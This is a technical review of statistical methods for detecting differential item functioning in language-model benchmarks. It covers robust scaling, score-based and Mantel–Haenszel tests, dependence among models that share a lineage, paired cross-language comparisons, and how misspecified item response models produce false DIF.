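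Their simulations with ten countries are useful because all the DIF ran in one direction, making items one to three logits easier. In one setting, it affected 7 of 15 items in one country. The typical error in a country's average ability was still under 0.05, compared with about 0.3 for a model that ignored DIF. But each country had at least 1,000 respondents, far more than the number of language models in most evaluations.

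### DIF items as outliers

Halpin (2024), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, starts from the same ambiguity but treats it as a problem of outliers. The analyst fits the 2PL model to each group separately, with average ability set to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Each item then gives its own estimate of the ability difference:

$$Y_j=\frac{d_{1j}-d_{0j}}{a_{1j}}$$

where the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the focal and reference groups. All clean items estimate the same number, while items with DIF in their intercepts give different ones.

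Halpin combines these estimates in a weighted average that ignores outliers. An item that is $r$ standard errors from the current average gets the weight $(1-(r/1.96)^2)^2$, or zero if $r$ is above 1.96. For example, an item one standard error away gets a weight of 0.55. The analyst recomputes the average and the weights until they stop changing, and then tests each item's distance from the final average. In the example with one bad translation, if every gap has a standard error of 0.3, item 5 is four standard errors from the others and gets no weight. The estimated gap is then 0.5, compared with 0.74 for a plain average.

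Halpin proves that the estimate stays bounded if fewer than half of the items have DIF. This limit doesn't become stricter when discriminations vary, unlike the one that Chen and colleagues give. But the guarantee is weaker, as Halpin acknowledges, because the estimate can still be wrong even though DIF can't pull it arbitrarily far away.

If three of the five translations are bad, the procedure has two possible solutions, 0.5 and 1.7, and selects 1.7 because three items are consistent with it. Halpin (2026), in *robustDIF*, an R package for the method, recommends plotting the function that the procedure minimizes to check that it has one clear minimum. Two low points would show that the data support two different sets of DIF items.

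The package can test an item's intercept, its slope or both together. In its example, one of five items has DIF. The test flags that item, which has an estimated DIF of 0.35 and a p-value of 0.0004. An item without DIF has an estimate of −0.36 but a p-value of 0.14, because its standard error is more than twice as large. These two deviations nearly cancel, so the plain and robust averages are both 0.38. *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) compares these averages to test whether DIF distorts the ability difference between the groups. This could help someone who cares more about a benchmark's overall language gap than about single items.

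Wang, Liu and Liu (2022) use a closely related method, robust regression. If an analyst plots each item's difficulty in Swahili against its difficulty in English, the clean items should lie close to a straight line. According to Wallin and Huang, the method measures an item's DIF by its residual from such a regression and fits the line robustly so that DIF items don't distort it.

Timo Bechger and Gunter Maris avoid the sparsity assumption by testing pairs of items, whose relative difficulty doesn't depend on the common scale. But as Halpin points out, their 2015 test doesn't give a result for individual items, and a benchmark of 250 items has 31,125 pairs.

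### Scores that drift along a covariate

"Score-based" DIF tests answer a different question from the decorrelated score test, despite the similar name. *Score-Based Tests of Differential Item Functioning in the Two-Parameter Model* (Wang, Strobl and colleagues, 2016) uses them to test whether an item's parameters change somewhere along a covariate, without first dividing the respondents into groups. For language models, the covariate could be the release date.

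The analyst fits one model without DIF, computes each respondent's contribution to the score of every item parameter, and sorts the respondents by the covariate. The contributions to each score sum to zero over all respondents. If the item is stable, the running total of its contributions should fluctuate around zero. Suppose the four oldest models each contribute 0.3 to an item's score and the four newest each contribute −0.3. The running total then climbs to 1.2 and returns to zero, and its peak shows where the change happened. The test compares the size of these peaks with what would be expected by chance.

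Score-based tests also decorrelate scores, so they can be confused with Ning and Liu's test. Wang, Strobl and colleagues multiply the running totals by the inverse square root of the scores' covariance matrix, which makes the totals for different parameters independent of one another. Ning and Liu's test instead decorrelates scores to cancel the errors of a penalized fit. Score-based tests don't need this correction because they use a fit without a penalty.

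The tests need no named anchors, but the fitted model treats every item as free of DIF. When many items have DIF, the tests therefore probably have the same weakness as testing each item against all the others. The simulations did not cover this case, since only one of five items had DIF.

Ability can also change along the covariate. Newer language models tend to be better, and in an analysis that ignored this, every item would appear to have DIF. Wang, Strobl and colleagues solve this problem by estimating a separate ability distribution for each level of the covariate, which requires a considerably larger sample. With eight levels, they needed as many as 9,600 respondents for about 80% power to detect a change in slope.

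### Matching on the total score

The Mantel–Haenszel test and logistic regression compare respondents who have the same total score, without estimating ability. Suppose that, among respondents with 150 correct answers out of 250, 20 of the 40 working in English solve an item, but only 10 of the 40 working in Swahili do. The odds of success are 1 in English and one third in Swahili, a ratio of 3. The Mantel–Haenszel test combines these odds ratios across all total scores and checks whether the result differs from 1.

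Logistic regression replaces the separate comparisons with one equation, in which $S$ is the total score and $x$ the group:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=b_0+b_1S+b_2x+b_3Sx$$

Here $b_2$ captures uniform DIF and $b_3$ captures non-uniform DIF. The Mantel–Haenszel test has no equivalent of $b_3$, so it can miss an item that, compared with the other group, is harder for one group's weak respondents and easier for its strong ones. Logistic regression can also easily include other covariates.

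The Mantel–Haenszel test uses the total score in place of anchors, so it implicitly assumes that the other items are free of DIF, as *Item Response Theory* (2021) notes. Even if they are, matching on the total score is exact only under the 1PL model, where the total contains everything the answers reveal about ability. Wallin and Huang point out that this is not true under the 2PL model. Respondents from groups of different ability can then have equal totals but still differ in ability on average, so an item without DIF can appear to have it. This error should shrink as the benchmark gets longer, because the total score measures ability more precisely.

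### Which method for which benchmark

| Method | What it assumes about DIF | Covariates | What it tests | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelated score test | Sparse, with no proven limit | Several at once | Any single DIF parameter, or a whole item | None released |
| Chen and colleagues | Under half of items in the 1PL model, fewer if slopes vary, more if effects balance | Two groups; more only in outline | Each item's intercept | R package announced |
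| Robust scaling | Under half of items | Two groups | Intercept, slope or both | robustDIF |
| Score-based tests | Few items | Usually one, which may be continuous | Single parameters or sets of them | scDIFtest |
| Mantel–Haenszel | Little or none in the total score | Two groups | Uniform DIF | Standard packages |
| Logistic regression | Little or none in the total score | Several at once | Uniform and non-uniform DIF | Standard packages |

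For a benchmark with two groups, such as English and Swahili, robust scaling is the natural alternative. It needs no penalty and can detect changes in slope, which translation faults may well cause. Its maintained package, *robustDIF*, accepts models already fitted in other common R packages. The main drawback of robust scaling is that it needs a separate 2PL fit for each group, so a benchmark of 250 items requires 500 item parameters in each language. Chen and colleagues' method shares the slopes between the groups and fits about 750 parameters in total, so it may be better when respondents are scarce and slope changes seem unlikely.

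With many covariates, there are fewer good options. Logistic regression is the practical alternative, and any new method should outperform it. The method of Ouyang, Cui and colleagues has stronger theory but covers only uniform DIF. For analysts mainly interested in combinations, such as one model family working in one language with one prompt format, another option is a multilevel model that Ren and colleagues published in 2026 and that Wallin and Huang describe. It pulls the estimates for small groups toward what the separate effects of the characteristics would predict. Eleven languages, five model families and three formats make 165 combinations, many of which would contain only a handful of models.

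The decorrelated score test is most useful when an analyst has several covariates, suspects changes in slope as well as difficulty, and wants a p-value for a particular effect. No other method in the table handles all three within an item response model without known anchors. With only two groups, the test has fewer advantages, so the lack of software and of a proof for DIF models matters more.

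## Language models as the sample of test takers

The decorrelated score test, like its alternatives, treats the respondents as many independent draws from a population. This assumption is reasonable for 2,500 students sitting an exam but poor for 100 language models from a leaderboard, because many of the models are modified copies of one another and nobody sampled them at random.

### Few models and many items

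Wang, Liu and Harring's smallest simulation had 500 respondents and 12 items, but benchmark data usually have more items than respondents. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a blog post from August 2026, analyzes the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions. *Lost in Benchmarks?*, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, applies IRT to 41,871 items and only 12 models.

Adding items to a benchmark doesn't make up for having too few models. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, simulated 1,000 models and increased the number of items from 200 to 5,000. The estimates of the models' abilities improved, but the estimates of item difficulty and discrimination hardly did. When they kept the items fixed and added models, the item estimates improved and the ability estimates stayed about the same. The item estimates depend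 on the number of models because each model contributes one answer to an item, and new items don't add any answers to the old ones.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found that the standard errors of item parameters shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Long benchmarks help DIF analysis, however, because they measure ability well. Under the 1PL model, 250 items with an information of 0.2 each give a standard error of only 0.14 logits for a model's ability.

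Having many items also causes computational problems. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated answers under three IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could give unreliable results about items and rankings when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed, and leaderboard abilities are often skewed or clustered.

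This is a problem for the decorrelated score test, because Wang, Liu and Harring fit their model by a penalized form of marginal maximum likelihood and need reliable results for single items. Qu and colleagues show that this kind of fitting can fail. They ran mirt, a standard R package that uses the EM algorithm, on 2,211 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It worked for benchmarks of 541 and 756 items but failed to converge on the other four, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. They attribute the failures to items that nearly every model answers the same way and pairs of items with nearly identical answers. Py-irt, a package for larger datasets, was much less accurate in their simulations. A model that adds several DIF parameters to every item is unlikely to be easier to fit.

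### What 50 models per group can detect

Suppose an analyst compares two separate groups of 50 models on an item that each group solves half the time. If the models' abilities are known, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is about 0.4 logits, which gave the earlier interval of ±0.78 logits for 100 respondents. Detecting a difference with 80% power at the 5% level requires a true difference of $1.96+0.84=2.8$ standard errors, or 1.1 logits. A difference that large would lower a model's chance of success from 50% to 25%.

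An analyst who tests all 250 items of MGSM will probably want to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 250, which keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 5%. It raises the threshold for flagging an item from 1.96 to 3.72, and 80% power then requires a difference of 1.8 logits, enough to lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to 14%. The test would detect the 1.32-logit shift of Item B from the first example 91% of the time without the correction and 34% with it. Detecting a shift of half a logit would take about 250 models per group without the correction and 670 with it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict alternative.

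These figures are close to the best case, and several common features of AI data make them worse:

- **Easy items.** If both groups solve the item 90% of the time, the standard error is 0.67 instead of 0.4, because most of the answers are the same.
- **Clustered abilities.** Suppose half of each group is three logits above the item's difficulty and half is three logits below it. The group still solves the item half the time, but the strong models almost always succeed and the weak ones almost always fail, so few answers are informative. The standard error is 0.94.
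- **Groups of different ability.** When the analyst also has to estimate the item's discrimination, it is hard to separate the effect of the group from the effect of ability. If the groups' average abilities are two standard deviations apart, the standard error rises from 0.4 to roughly 0.57.

Changes in discrimination are harder to find than changes in difficulty. An item in an earlier example had a discrimination of 1 in English and 0.4 in Swahili. With 50 models per group and known abilities that follow a standard normal distribution, a test of the slope would detect that difference only about 24% of the time.

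A benchmark with 100 models can reveal a badly broken item, such as a translation that drops a "not", but it will usually miss an awkward phrase that lowers accuracy by a few percentage points. An unflagged item may still have substantial DIF.

### Models that share a lineage

The calculation so far assumes that the 100 models are independent. But two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B start from the same weights, so if the base model memorized an item during training, both versions will probably solve it. Models derived from the same base model form a lineage.

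Survey statisticians measure the cost of this kind of dependence by the design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of an average. For lineages of $m$ models each, it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the answers of two models from the same lineage to the same item, after allowing for their abilities and the item's difficulty. Suppose $\rho=0.5$ and there are 20 lineages of five models, with each lineage entirely inside one of the two groups. The design effect is then 3, so the 100 models carry about as much information as 33 independent ones.

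A test that ignores this uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of $\sqrt3$. It flags a clean item whenever a standard normal variable falls outside $\pm1.96/\sqrt3=\pm1.13$, which happens 26% of the time. Among 250 clean items, that is about 64 false flags instead of 12 or 13. The Bonferroni correction, which is meant to make even one false flag unlikely, would still leave about eight.

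| Correlation within a lineage | Design effect | 100 models count as | False flag rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 56 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 24 | 34% |

The size of the correlation depends on how closely the models are related. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, fitted a 2PL model to 24 language models' answers to MMLU questions and examined what the 2PL fit left unexplained. Of the 276 pairs of language models, the two with the highest correlations were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The data showed weak signs of structure beyond a single ability. These signs disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, but remained when Ali instead removed five other models at random.

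On the other hand, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models of the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other models. It studied numerical errors in rough estimates rather than right and wrong answers, so its result is only loosely comparable. Together, the two results suggest that 0.5 is plausible for near-duplicates but too high for models that share only a brand name.

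A model's name doesn't always show which other models it is related to, either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Much of the agreement presumably comes from wrong options that attract all models, which an IRT model treats as part of the item's difficulty. But on another leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

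An analyst can check for such relationships by subtracting the predicted chance of success from each answer's score and correlating two models' residuals across all items. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) includes this measure among its baselines, for 18 models from six families. The analyst then has to compare the average correlation for pairs within a lineage with the average for unrelated pairs rather than with zero. Fitting an item's difficulty makes its residuals add up to about zero, so with 18 models the average correlation is about −0.06 even if they are all independent. Averaging over items can also hide a single memorized item that a whole lineage may answer correctly.

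One way to deal with lineages is to keep a single model from each. Zheng and Yang do something similar when they compare rankings, keeping one model for each combination of owner and family. This reduces their datasets from between 1,823 and 5,000 models to between 204 and 673. The remaining models may still not be independent, since two owners who fine-tuned the same base model are counted separately.

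The other way is to keep all the models but treat the lineage as the unit of analysis. The analyst adds up the score contributions of all models in a lineage and estimates the variance from these totals, using a type of robust variance formula. With 20 lineages of five and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for the item solved half the time is 0.69, compared with 0.89 from keeping one model per lineage. But 80% power still requires a shift of 1.9 logits, or 3.2 after the Bonferroni correction. Adding more fine-tuned versions would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number of models in each, 20 lineages would provide only as much information as 40 independent models.

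Some comparisons have too few lineages for either approach. If every Phi model in a dataset came from a single base, the models might do badly on an item because of something typical of Phi models or because of an accident in that one training run. No statistical test can tell these apart without a second Phi lineage. Someone auditing a leaderboard could sensibly limit the comparison to the models in the dataset, where the difference is real whatever caused it, but could not then claim that the next Phi model will also do badly on the item.

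### The same model in two languages

Dependence has a different effect when the analyst compares languages or prompt formats, because each lineage then appears in both groups. The same distinction arises in school tests, where pupils in one class resemble each other and a comparison can be between classes or between pupils within a class. In simulations, French and Finch, in *Hierarchical Logistic Regression*, found that ordinary logistic regression did not hold its error rate at 5% when whole classes or similar clusters belonged to one group. A version that allowed for the clusters did, but its power was often low. When every cluster contained both groups, the two methods performed about equally well.

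The size of the problem varies, though. When *Assessment of Differential Item Functioning in Health-Related Outcomes* repeated the comparison for questions with more than two ordered answers, the extra false flags were negligible, although more common when the groups lay between clusters.

Comparing model families is like comparing classes, while comparing English and Swahili is more like comparing groups within classes. The link between the two language groups is much stronger, though, because the same model answers both versions of the item. A model that is good at a certain kind of problem will tend to solve both versions, so its two answers are positively correlated, and the difference between them varies less than the difference between the answers of two separate models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the same effect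 for two models that answer the same questions, where it makes the paired standard error smaller than the unpaired one.

A test that ignores the pairing is therefore too cautious. Suppose 50 models answer an item in both languages and the correlation between a model's two answers, at fixed ability, is 0.5. The true standard error is 0.28, but an unpaired test uses 0.4. Its false flag rate is then 0.6% instead of 5%, and it would detect a shift of 0.8 logits only 52% of the time, compared with 81% for a paired test.

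McNemar's test is the simplest paired method. Suppose that, of the 50 models, 30 solve both versions, 8 solve neither, 10 solve only the English one and 2 solve only the Swahili one. An unpaired test compares 40 successes with 32 and gets a statistic of about 1.8, which isn't significant. McNemar's test uses only the 12 models whose results differ:

$$\frac{10-2}{\sqrt{10+2}}=2.3$$

This is significant, but it isn't evidence of DIF, because the models may simply be weaker in Swahili. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares Chinese and English answers with tests of this kind and warns that the results are not conventional DIF, because the tests don't adjust for an underlying trait.

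Under the 1PL model, however, we can estimate DIF from the same counts. If every model loses the same amount of ability in Swahili, $\log(10/2)=1.6$ estimates the item's gap $g_j=c+\Delta_j$, the sum of the ability difference and the DIF. Anything that makes the item easier for a model in both languages cancels out. If twice as many models solve only the English version of a typical item as solve only the Swahili version, the ability difference $c$ is about 0.7 logits and the remaining 0.9 is DIF. With 12 informative models, the standard error of the gap is about 0.8, so this item would need more data.

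Dhar and colleagues have paired data, since the same 102 or 103 models answer every language version. But they fit the IRT model separately in each language and take their standard errors from the Fisher information, which doesn't account for the pairing. Ignoring the pairing makes their test more conservative, while any lineages in the sample make it less so. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

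Pairing removes only some of the lineage problem. If all the derivatives of a base model are unusually good at problems about clocks, that skill helps them in both languages and cancels out. But if the base model was trained on an item only in English, all its derivatives will share an English advantage, and an analyst who counts them separately will overstate the evidence. The lineage totals from the previous section handle both kinds of dependence, because a model's English and Swahili answers belong to the same lineage.

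### Repeated samples and probabilities

Asking a model the same question several times reduces the noise in its answers but, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, doesn't create new independent respondents. A model's repeated replies therefore shouldn't be counted as separate respondents, even when few models are available.

In the four datasets of *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the errors of two repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. After removing the part of the error that all models share, the correlation for the same model was still roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

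At the lower value, 0.6, an analyst who samples each of 50 models per group ten times and counts the samples as 500 respondents per group gets a design effect of 6.4 and a false flag rate of 44%. Averaging each model's ten answers is valid, but lowers the standard error only from 0.4 to 0.32. Unlimited samples would lower it only to 0.31, while adding 50 independent models per group instead would lower it to 0.28. At temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely reply, repeated sampling has almost no benefit.

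The samples also need separate random seeds. In 12 runs of 30 to 100 passes through a benchmark, with a separate seed for every answer, Ali found no detectable dependence between questions. When all the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt, the answers tended to be right or wrong together. This violates the independence between items that the IRT models assume.

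For many models, the probability assigned to each option of a multiple-choice item is available. The probability of the correct option can then replace the 0 or 1 that marks an answer wrong or right, and it is more informative. Takayama and Shimizu fit the usual 2PL model to these fractional responses. The method works because the score depends on the response $Y_i$ only through $Y_i-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted value. If $Q_i$ is the probability that language model $i$ assigns to the correct option, $Q_i-p_i$ also averages zero under the 2PL model. An analyst could make the same substitution in the decorrelated score.

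In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. Adding models with right-or-wrong answers to 100 models with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives precise and noisy answers the same weight. The size of these effects depends on how much the simulated probabilities vary, which Takayama and Shimizu chose. The simulated models were also independent, whereas five versions of Llama would share a lineage even if they all supplied probabilities.

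Fractional and right-or-wrong responses aren't interchangeable. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct option, its fractional response is 0.6, but at temperature zero it will choose that option every time and score 1. For 22 models that appear on two leaderboards, Takayama and Shimizu found that right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities. If a DIF analysis used probabilities for one model family and right-or-wrong answers for another, this discrepancy would look like a difference in ability, or like DIF to the extent that it varied between items. Converting all the responses to right-or-wrong answers avoids this but loses the extra precision. The conversion is also often unavoidable, because some providers don't reveal probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers may not have a usable one.

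Fractional responses also change the variance. The decorrelated score test normally assumes that an answer has variance $p(1-p)$, which is correct for zeros and ones but too large for most probabilities. The test would again flag too few items, with a false flag rate of about 0.6% if the true variance were half the assumed one. To benefit from the extra precision, the analyst must estimate the variance from the data.

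## What happens when the item response model is wrong

The guarantees so far assume that the fitted IRT model contains the process that produced the answers. If it doesn't, the model is misspecified, and estimating the variance from the data is also part of the remedy. Ning and Liu proved that their test can still be valid under misspecification, but only as a test of a parameter in the wrong model. That parameter can be far from zero for an item that has no DIF.

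### The least false parameter

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. No slope is the true one, but as data accumulate, the estimated slope still settles at the slope of the best-fitting line. Ning and Liu use the corresponding value for any misspecified model. It is the parameter vector $\boldsymbol\xi^o$ that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\boldsymbol\xi)=E^*\left[\log\frac{f^*(\mathbf Y,\mathbf x)}{f(\mathbf Y,\mathbf x;\boldsymbol\xi)}\right]$$

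where $f^*$ is the true distribution of a respondent's answers $\mathbf Y$ and characteristics $\mathbf x$, $f$ is their distribution under the fitted model, and the average $E^*$ is over the true distribution. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Statisticians call $\boldsymbol\xi^o$ the least false parameter. Its focal component is $\psi^o$, and the null hypothesis becomes $\psi^o=0$.

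The test statistic needs a new denominator. The old one came from the partial information, which equals the variance of the decorrelated score only when the model is correct. Ning and Liu estimate that variance directly. Let $L_i$ be respondent $i$'s negative log-likelihood and $\hat s_i$ the respondent's contribution to the decorrelated score:

$$\hat s_i=\nabla_\psi L_i(0,\hat{\boldsymbol\eta})-\hat{\mathbf w}^\top\nabla_\eta L_i(0,\hat{\boldsymbol\eta}),\qquad U^o=\frac{\sum_i\hat s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\hat s_i^2}}$$

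The analyst again compares $U^o$ with ±1.96. $U^o$ uses a robust or "sandwich" variance, so named because the squared scores sit between two copies of the inverse information in the variance of an estimate. The confidence interval for the one-step estimate becomes $\tilde\psi\pm1.96\sqrt{\sum_i\hat s_i^2}\,/\,(n\hat I_{\psi|\eta})$.

Misspecification also affects the choice of $\hat{\mathbf w}$. The weights that best predict the focal score also make the decorrelated score insensitive to errors in the nuisance parameters when the model is correct, but the two sets of weights can differ when it is wrong. Ning and Liu's theorem needs the weights that make the score insensitive, which come from second derivatives. Wang and colleagues regress scores on scores, which gives the weights that predict best. Suppose that the cross information in the two-parameter example is still 0.6 but the regression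 gives $w=0.4$. An error of 0.1 in $\eta$ then shifts the score, multiplied by $\sqrt{900}$, by $30\times0.2\times0.1=0.6$. An analyst who adopts the robust variance should therefore also use the second-derivative constraint from Ning and Liu's original algorithm.

For linear regression, Ning and Liu prove that the robust test is valid under nearly the same conditions as before. The main added condition is that $s\,(\log nd)^5/n$ must go to zero, where $s$ is the number of nonzero parameters. With 900 respondents and the 5,520 parameters of the MGSM model, this expression is about 970 even for $s=1$, so the theorem again doesn't guarantee that the test works. Ning and Liu don't verify the conditions for item response models.

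### Adding up scores within lineages

The theorem also assumes independent respondents. If only the lineages are independent of one another, the analyst can replace the individual contributions with lineage totals. For $G$ lineages,

$$t_g=\sum_{i\in g}\hat s_i,\qquad U^o_{\text{lin}}=\frac{\sum_{g=1}^{G}t_g}{\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G}t_g^2}}$$

Ning and Liu do not give this extension, which uses lineage totals to compute the denominator of the test statistic. Suppose two language models from one lineage contribute 0.3 each and two from another contribute −0.1 each, so the numerator is 0.4. If the analyst treats the four models as independent, the denominator is 0.45 and the statistic is 0.89. With lineage totals, the denominator rises to 0.63 and the statistic falls to 0.63.

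$U^o_{\text{lin}}$ can never exceed $\sqrt G$, which it reaches when all the totals are equal. With three lineages the maximum is 1.73, so the test can't flag any item at the 5% level. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 3.72 for 250 items requires at least 14 lineages, and with only 14 their totals would have to be almost equal. For a joint test of several parameters, the corresponding version of $T$ can't exceed $G$. The joint test of an MGSM item's 20 DIF parameters has a threshold of 31.4, so $T$ can't reach it with 20 lineages.

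### A clean item that looks two logits harder

The robust variance gives a correct margin of error around $\psi^o$, but it does not make $\psi^o$ equal to the item's DIF. Suppose an item has discrimination 2 and difficulty 0 in both groups. Everyone in the weaker group has an ability of −1, and everyone in the stronger group has +1. An analyst then fits the 1PL model, which fixes the discrimination at 1.

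| Group | Ability | True log-odds | Chance of success | True difficulty | Difficulty under the 1PL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | −1 | −2 | 12% | 0 | +1 |
| Stronger | +1 | +2 | 88% | 0 | −1 |

The 1PL model needs a difficulty of +1 to match log-odds of −2 at an ability of −1, and a difficulty of −1 to match log-odds of +2 at an ability of +1. The item therefore appears to be two logits harder for the weaker group, although it has no DIF. The least false parameter is two logits away from zero, so a valid test of $\psi^o=0$ should reject. With 50 language models per group and known abilities, it would reject more than 95% of the time, and more data would make it even more likely to flag the item falsely.

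An item with discrimination $a$ has a false shift of $(a-1)\Delta$ between groups whose abilities differ by $\Delta$. With a gap of 0.8 logits, roughly Qwen 3 32B's gap between English and Swahili, an item with discrimination 2 would have a false shift of 0.8 logits. If the two groups had the same abilities, the shift would be zero, because the curve would be wrong in the same way for both. An item with discrimination 0.5 has a false shift in the other direction, so it looks too easy for the weaker group.

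When items vary in discrimination and the groups differ in ability, almost every item has a nonzero DIF parameter in the 1PL model. This also breaks the sparsity assumption, so the test's initial lasso fit may be poor.

Wang and colleagues estimate each item's discrimination, which avoids this error as long as abilities vary enough within each group. In the example, they don't vary within either group. A steep item without DIF and a flatter item with two logits of DIF fit the log-odds of −2 and +2 equally well, and no amount of data from these two groups could distinguish them.

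### An item that needs a second skill

Estimating the discrimination doesn't help if an item requires a skill that the other items don't. Suppose a benchmark tests arithmetic, and one of its problems also requires knowing how many points a free throw is worth in basketball. The log-odds of solving that problem are $\theta_1+\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ is arithmetic ability and $\theta_2$ is sports knowledge. Two model families are equally good at arithmetic, but the second is one logit lower on sports knowledge.

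An IRT model with a single ability estimates that ability from the other items, so its estimates for the two families are equal. The basketball problem then looks one logit harder for the second family. If knowledge of sports also varies within each family, with a standard deviation of 1, the problem looks about 0.86 logits harder instead, because averaging over a skill the model omits flattens the item's response curve.

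Unlike the steep item, the basketball problem meets the definition of DIF, since language models of equal arithmetic ability have different chances of solving it. But as with geometry questions in an algebra test, the difference would disappear if the analyst matched the families on both arithmetic and knowledge of sports. The question is faulty only if the benchmark shouldn't measure knowledge of sports. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* lists both DIF and multidimensionality (more than one underlying ability) as typical reasons why item parameters differ between groups. Zheng and Yang allow for several dimensions when they compare model families.

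A second skill distorts the results more when many items require it. If 60% of the items required knowledge of sports, the sparsity assumption would make those items the baseline, and the analysis would flag the pure arithmetic problems as too easy for the second family.

### Guessing and problems with many steps

Guessing changes the shape of an item's curve, mostly at the lower end. On a four-option multiple-choice item with discrimination 1, difficulty 0 and a guessing floor of 0.25, respondents at ability −1 succeed 45% of the time and those at +1 succeed 80% of the time. Under a 1PL model, which has no guessing parameter, the item's difficulty is −0.81 in a group at −1 and −0.38 in a group at +1, so it looks 0.43 logits easier for the weaker group. A 2PL model can't remove the error, because the true curve's slope on the log-odds scale is about 0.60 near ability −1 and 0.92 near +1,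 so the item appears to have non-uniform DIF. This is a concern for MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but hardly for MGSM, which requires a numerical answer.

The logistic curve is also symmetric, rising toward 1 in the same way that it falls toward 0. Huang, Bolt and Lyu (2024), in *Investigating item complexity as a source of cross-national DIF in TIMSS*, studied what happens when the true curve is not. They used a model with an extra exponent:

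$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\big[\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)\big]^{\xi_j}$$

If a solver must get $\xi_j$ independent, equally hard steps right to solve a problem, the solver's probability of success has this form. Exponents below 1 suit items with more than one way to reach the answer, including guessing. With an exponent of 1, the model is the ordinary 2PL.

One simulation had 20 countries, with average abilities from −1.8 to 1.8 and 10,000 respondents in each. Nineteen items followed the 2PL model, one had an asymmetric curve, and none had DIF. The index of apparent DIF was the average squared distance between two countries' fitted curves, multiplied by 100. By convention, 0.3 is moderate and 0.8 is large. When the asymmetric item had an exponent of 15, the index between the weakest and strongest countries was 0.82 under the 2PL model, a typical gap of nine percentage points. Fitting the correct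 curve reduced it to 0.007. For an item with an exponent of 0.4, the index fell from 0.52 to 0.014.

Huang and colleagues then analyzed real answers from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science assessment, comparing countries with low and high average scores. Allowing an asymmetric curve cut the apparent DIF by at least half for 26% to 50% of the mathematics items, depending on the year, grade and format. One of these items, whose DIF index fell from 0.96 to 0.09, asked students to list all the numbers that satisfy a condition, so a single omission made the answer wrong.

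These percentages probably overstate the role of misspecification somewhat. Huang and colleagues tried six exponents for each item and counted the item if any of them halved its DIF, so some items would have improved by chance. Still, the two kinds of curve fit the data almost equally well but led to very different conclusions about DIF, so an analyst can't rely on overall fit to choose between them. Matching on the total score doesn't avoid the problem either. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Bolt and Liao that found the same artificial DIF with the Mantel–Haenszel test.

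MGSM, a translated mathematics benchmark, meets both conditions for this kind of false DIF. Its word problems take several steps, and language models tend to be weaker in Swahili than in English.

### Items that depend on one another

Items that share a passage or a topic may violate the assumption that answers are independent once ability is fixed. Guastadisegni, Cagnone and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Lagrange Multiplier Test for Assessing Measurement Invariance*, measured how such violations affect classical score tests of DIF, including a robust version. They simulated tests of 10 or 20 items without DIF, taken by two groups whose average abilities differed by 0.9. A fifth or half of the items shared an extra random effect, which made a respondent's answers to them correlated beyond what ability explains.

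When the shared effect was weak, the robust test and the usual test based on second derivatives mostly had false flag rates close to 5%. When it was strong, both flagged too many clean items, and the excess grew with the sample size. The robust variance did not help. A third version, which estimates the information from products of scores, had the highest false flag rates throughout. Wang and colleagues estimate $\mathbf W$ from products of this kind, so this result is a reason to test their procedure under dependence too.

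Guastadisegni and colleagues distinguish two ways of wrongly flagging a clean item. If the item's least false parameter is zero, the flag is a Type I error, and a better variance formula can help. If the parameter isn't zero, they call the flag a false positive, which no variance formula can prevent. Strong dependence between items mainly causes false positives, much as the basketball problem does.

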